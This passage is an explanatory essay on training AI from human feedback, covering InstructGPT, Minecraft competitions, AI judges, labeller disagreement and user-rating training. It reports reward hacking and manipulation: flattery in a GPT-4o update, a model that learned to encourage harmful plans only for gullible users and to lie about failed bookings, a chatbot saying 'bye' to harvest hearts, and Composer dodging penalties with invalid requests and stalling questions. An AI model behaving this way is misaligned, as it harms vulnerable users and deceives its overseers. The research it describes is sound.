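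This training made the largest model worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues mostly corrected this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

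### Live reward, imitation and RLHF compared

The methods ask different things of a teacher:

| | Live human reward | Imitation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher supplies | Rewards and punishments | Examples of play | Choices between clips or answers, often with some examples |
| When | While the agent acts, within about a second | Usually before training, but during it with DAgger | After the agent has acted, at the teacher's own pace |
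| How much | About 1,000 signals in 15 minutes for Deep TAMER | From a few laps of a track to 40,000 hours of video | 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game; rankings for 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT |
| Can the teacher adapt to the learner? | Yes, from one move to the next | Not with old recordings; yes with DAgger | Only if new comparisons show the latest agent's behaviour |
| After the teacher leaves | The agent keeps what it has learned, or a predictor takes over the rating, as in GUIDE | The agent goes on copying | The reward model can rate any amount of new behaviour |
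| How an error spreads | To the next moves and similar situations, often in view of the teacher | The agent repeats the error and may drift into situations nobody recorded | Into the reward model, where the agent can search for behaviour that the error overrates |

If a teacher mistakenly approves of standing at the edge of the pit during live training, the character stands there and the teacher probably notices within seconds. A clone stands there about as often as its teacher did. In RLHF, an agent may practise for hundreds of hours with a reward model that rewards standing there, and become very good at reaching the edge, before anyone compares another clip.

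Separating the teacher from the agent also has advantages. The reward model pools answers from many people, which smooths out some of their random mistakes before the agent learns from them. Changes in the teachers' standards should also matter less, because old comparisons stay true. For example, a direct route is better than a detour regardless of how the agent behaved before.

A teacher who chooses between two clips can express very little. Metz and colleagues call comparisons a very limited way to provide feedback, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per person per hour. The teacher can't set up an easier exercise, show the right move or warn the agent about what comes next.

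### What pretraining changes

Christiano and colleagues' agents began with random play, so they had to learn what a paddle does as well as what people wanted. GPT-3 could already write in many styles about many subjects before the contractors saw it, because it had learned to predict text during a long first stage called *pretraining*. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. The human-feedback stage used less than 2% as much computing and data as pretraining.

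Feedback mostly selects among abilities the model already has, because training penalizes it for straying from the starting model. In the earlier example, an answer that began with a 10% chance became the usual one. If the starting model gave the preferred answer only once in a million tries, the same reward and penalty would raise that to about once in 18,000. A weaker penalty would allow a larger change, but the model would still have to produce the answer by luck before the reward model could reward it.

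Examples can do much of this selecting without comparisons. *LIMA* fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. The model learned to follow particular answer formats from a handful of examples. A thousand examples could hardly have taught an untrained network to write English, so nearly all the model's knowledge must have come from pretraining.

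A pretrained learner therefore needs less teaching, and a few lessons, good or bad, can change much of its behaviour. The creature in Black & White was similar on a small scale. Its designers had already built in how to eat, throw and attack, so the player only had to teach it when to do each.

### A test in Minecraft

The 2021 and 2022 MineRL BASALT competitions let researchers try imitation and feedback on the same tasks. Teams had to build Minecraft agents that could find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The tasks had no score. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task, and human judges compared videos of the finished agents. Teams could use almost any method, including up to ten hours of human feedback during training.

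*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that imitation did better than feedback in the 2021 competition. The winning team, KAIROS, combined a model trained to imitate human movement with hand-written rules and a program that recognised caves, animals and other features. The runner-up used a form of inverse reinforcement learning on recordings of human play alone.

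The third-placed team, NotYourRL, followed Ibarz and colleagues' method but ran short of time, so it labelled clips by rule instead of asking people. The rules always ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels more than 80% of the time, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained only by imitation. The model may have learned to recognise human play without learning what a waterfall or an animal pen was for. None of the top teams used live human feedback.

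In 2022, teams could start from VPT, OpenAI's model that had learned from Minecraft videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores, where higher is better:

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Cloned movement, object recognition and scripts | 0.73 |
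| UniTeam (second) | Finding the most similar recorded situation and copying the player's actions | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Improved behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation with comparisons by people | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation with a reward model based on comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

The two teams that tried to learn from comparisons won research prizes but finished just below plain cloning. This is weak evidence against comparisons, because the gap is tiny and the organisers allowed only four days of training on one graphics processor for all four tasks together. KABasalt also had to overcome many technical problems to get reinforcement learning to work with VPT. Still, the results suggest that, on a small budget, good recordings and some hand-written rules are a safer choice than a reward model.

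Pretraining helped with the basics. Every 2022 agent could find its way around, and they differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. But the best agent still performed far worse than the human players, so knowing how to move through Minecraft wasn't enough to build a good house.

Another limit on comparisons is that they often end in a draw. In 2021 the judges called 80% of comparisons a draw, and in 2022 between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues caution that a change in how they recruited judges may explain some of the drop. If most comparisons are draws because both agents wander about without building anything, a reward model can learn little about building from them. Ibarz and colleagues had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. A demonstration or a pretrained agent helps in both games because it gives people something to prefer.

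### Automatic rewards and AI judges

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers of language models have since changed the recipe, from InstructGPT's single sequence of steps to the practice of 2026, in which they train many specialist models and merge them into one. By 2024, published recipes often replaced the separate reward model with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. They then added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central with its R1 model.

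Game researchers call a checkable reward "environment reward". A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, so no person has to judge the result. Models can practise far more with this kind of reward than with human comparisons. OpenAI's argument, which relies on training after pretraining being small in scale, therefore doesn't necessarily apply to newer models, which may acquire abilities at this stage as well as reveal them.

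Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes comparisons and *rubrics* as the two dominant kinds of feedback. A rubric is a list of criteria, and an AI judge usually decides whether an answer meets each one. The instructions for the BASALT animal pen would convert easily into a rubric with four criteria: the pen stands next to a house, holds at least two animals of one kind, has a gate, and was built without harming the village. If the criteria counted equally, a pen that lacked only the gate would earn 0.75.

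People can read the standard in a rubric, but not in a reward model's millions of parameters. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers often combine methods to reduce such weaknesses, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives several examples of systems that add program-checked rewards to AI models' judgements.

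AI models can write the rubrics too. In the experiments for *Rubricon* (2026), one AI system wrote the criteria, another scored the answers, and a third learned from the scores. No person rated anything during training, but the researchers measured success by how well the trained model's answers met rubrics that human experts had written for other tasks.

Human judgment also remains in the choice of tasks, the tests that define a correct answer, and the comparisons that still guide style and tone. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data is such a rich source that training on it is difficult to replace. *JudgmentBench* reports that few studies have directly tested rubrics against comparisons in expert fields, because researchers lacked data in which the same experts had provided both for the same tasks.

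With these changes, people label fewer individual pieces of behaviour and put more effort into setting standards that a program or an AI judge then applies. Leaving "has done no harm to the village" out of a rubric affects every pen the agent builds, whereas a player who punishes one bad move affects one agent in one kind of situation.

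## Does RLHF escape the problems of weak teachers?

RLHF removes some of the difficulties of live teaching, and the developer can select and train the labellers. But people still decide which answers are better, and the language model can pick up their shared mistakes, conflicting preferences and liking for flattery.

### Forty labellers

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is old by now, but Ouyang and colleagues published unusually full details of who taught it. They chose about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured how well people recognised sensitive or harmful text and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with it, and to save money they usually had only one person label each comparison.

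When two of these labellers judged the same answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each labeller independently finds it with probability C. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = C² + (1 − C)²

Agreement of 72.6% then implies a consistency of about 0.84. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites 63% agreement for Anthropic's annotators, which implies a consistency of about 0.75. In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four pieces of text. The researchers agreed with them 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would have given 25%.

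Differences in taste could also produce agreement of about 73%. If 84% of labellers always preferred one style of answer and 16% always preferred the other, two labellers chosen at random would agree 73% of the time, even though nobody had made a mistake. An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned its own labellers' habits. They hired a second group from the same agencies who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the first group did. The researchers also split the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of new labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers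 whose data they were trained on. This 2.8-point drop is much smaller than the 12 to 23 points Geva and colleagues found for some groups of writers in OpenBookQA.

This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned individual quirks, but it is weaker evidence about the wider public because both groups came from the same agencies and worked for the same client.

The instructions given to labellers can cause faults too. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. More careful labellers wouldn't have helped, because they would have followed that questionable instruction more faithfully.

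### Thousands of labellers

Some later projects used far more people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset of over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice in a sentence or two. People who judged code needed experience in software engineering, and those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree.

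These annotators scored 0.89 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but some of that agreement comes from filtering. For each pair of answers, the researchers kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose three people prefer the first answer (−2, −2 and −1) and two prefer the second (+2 and +3). The filter keeps the first three ratings, so the final label clearly favors the first answer. This improves the label if the other two people were careless, but if they had different needs, the filter removes their preferences from the reward model's training data.

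Large AI companies often disclose much less about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, including who produced new human data, what instructions those people received, and how much they were paid. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The questions and the list of companies had changed, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the researchers also found companies withholding facts they had previously published. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out how many people taught a model.

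Developers can also replace some labellers with AI models. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, while AI annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. This higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI annotators were more accurate, since AI judges tend to make the same errors.

### One score for two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. This usually includes the identity of the person choosing.

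In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80%. The answer that omits the grant then wins 80% of the comparisons given to the reward model, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.

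Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability and the penalty for diverging from it has a weight of 0.5, the odds of leaving out the grant rise by a factor of exp(1.39 / 0.5), or 16. The trained model leaves it out 94% of the time, although a fifth of the customers wanted to hear about it.

Comparisons also don't record how much each group cares. If reading about the grant makes a high-income student 1 unit worse off and a low-income student 10 units better off, mentioning it gives an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, however many there are. Asking people *how much* better an answer is would help, but different people may use the scale differently. In Nvidia's dataset, annotators from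 one agency mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another gave more hedged ones, although the two groups also judged different kinds of question.

With more than two possible answers, the results can be stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. Suppose now that 60% of customers have high incomes, and that people compare every pair of answers equally often:

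| Answer | High-income customers (60%) | Low-income customers (40%) | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 1st choice | 3rd choice | 60% |
| Short note | 2nd choice | 1st choice | 70% |
| Long explanation | 3rd choice | 2nd choice | 20% |

The short note ranks first, although most customers would prefer no mention. If the long explanation had not been an option, "no mention" would have won by 60% to 40%. High-income customers could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer the long explanation to the short note, the note's average would fall to 40% and "no mention" would win.

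Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range warns the developer that people may be judging by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then checked how often each reward model gave a harmful answer a higher score than a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots:

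| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the low end of its range gives any group that objects something like a veto. This works well when some labellers are objecting to danger, but it doesn't settle what the college chatbot should do, because whichever group doesn't get its way loses something. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority when an answer particularly affects that minority, or building models that different groups can adjust, but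 both approaches require someone to decide which groups count.

### The update that flattered its users

Users, unlike paid labellers, judge answers to their own questions and may enjoy hearing that they are right. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

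OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the ratings alone, so it's unclear how much of the change in behavior they caused.

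Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

That A/B test wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned of a similar problem in 2019, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labellers who had trained it. High ratings would show that the model had learned to satisfy those labellers, but not that their ratings reflected what the developer cared about.

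### Two users in a hundred

Flattery is easy to notice when a model flatters everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to mislead only the people who would reward it for doing so. They trained small language models on approval from users simulated by other language models.

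In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% gave good ratings for encouragement. The background notes for this 2% hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful plans of these users and continued to give the others appropriate advice, even in a version where the notes didn't reveal the 2% were gullible.

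This strategy earns the most reward. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of honest advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that treats everyone the same gets at most 0.98 approvals per conversation, by being honest, while one that identifies the other two and encourages only them gets 1.00. The gain is tiny, but the users' ratings include no penalty to offset it.

When 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, because the trained model scored about the same as the original. A human reviewer who read 100 random conversations would usually see only one or two with a susceptible user, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

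Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce it, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but it backfired when the task was to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The filter stopped the model from learning to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

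These experiments show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often real users would cause such results. The researchers deliberately chose settings where they expected trouble and had no human participants. Their argument requires only that a few real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible.

Paid labellers offer some protection because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer. It can't adapt to one labeller's weaknesses and can exploit only those that many labellers share. A chatbot's users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate.

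### Learning from hearts

Companies have continued to train models on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe experiments with Meta's chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a reply. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million past replies, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave three versions of the chatbot to different groups of real users:

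| | Hearts ignored | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user hadn't suggested ending the conversation. People often give a heart as they leave, so past replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this correlation, and the chatbot exploited it. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells in the version with the lower weight, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

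The people giving hearts were a small and unusual group of teachers. About one reply in 1,000 received a heart, compared with the one in twenty of Cobot's actions that drew a response. A 28% increase therefore means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Hearts were concentrated in subjects such as companionship and personal writing, and users rarely gave them when the chatbot correctly refused a request. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

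### Learning from accepted code

Coding tools get clearer feedback, because a programmer either uses a suggestion or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a system that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

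0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training works much like COACH, with acceptances in place of key presses. It also needs feedback on the current model's behaviour, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the next batch of data within two hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, programmers would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), with a fifth fewer interruptions.

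Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code on request. Daily Dose of Data Science dates its announcement to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can produce a new version from users' responses about every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

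Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It has to send a correctly formatted request to read a file or run a command, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid one. If a task has a 30% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting it earns −0.4 on average, while sending an invalid request earns 0. This resembles the behavior of the agents that ended an episode in a pit to avoid further punishment. The developers fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

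Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. This is convincing for code, where a missing edit is obvious, but less so for a chatbot that flatters people, because they may enjoy the flattery and reward it.

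Even with code, immediate approval can be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that maximising the acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to measure how much accepted text remained in the programmer's code, and its newer model raised that amount by 20%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, until the developers penalised unnecessary comments.

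A user's next message can also teach a model, and it gives more detail than a heart or a rejection. A model can often improve its answer after reading the user's complaint, so *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains it to give the better answer without the complaint. Training on real conversations this way improved scores on standard tests of following instructions and didn't reduce other abilities. But a complaint may apply only to one person or situation. If someone reading on a phone says that an answer is too long, the model shouldn't shorten its answers for everybody. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to learn when each correction applies, and notes that some messages provide no reliable lesson.

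### How developers respond

Developers can reduce many of these faults by selecting, training and instructing their labellers, as OpenAI and Nvidia did. Xu and colleagues' results with BlenderBot 3 also favour paid labels over public feedback.

Testing a model before release can catch faults that users would reward. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before users receive it. GitHub runs the suggested code, has an AI judge score it, asks its own developers to try the model, and only then starts an A/B test. The order matters because running the code reveals bugs even when a programmer would have accepted them.

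After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when users rated the model well. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. They may notice problems sooner, but they are unlikely to represent the people most susceptible to flattery. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because general tests may not trigger behaviour the model has learned to show only to certain users.

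### What scale fixes and what it spreads

With more labellers, random mistakes and any one person's quirks have less effect, so no single labeller can dominate the training the way User M could have if Cobot had learned one policy from all its users.

More labels don't correct a preference that most labellers share or an instruction they all follow. In the first college example, a random sample of 100 customers would estimate the size of the 80% majority to within about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about 0.8. The larger sample makes the developer more certain that most customers don't want to read about the grant, but the chatbot still leaves the grant out. Similarly, if most people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, collecting more ratings teaches the model to agree more reliably.

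A developer then gives the trained model to everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. But a shared model is easier to repair. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, whereas the owners of separately trained creatures in Black & White would each have to notice the fault and retrain their own.
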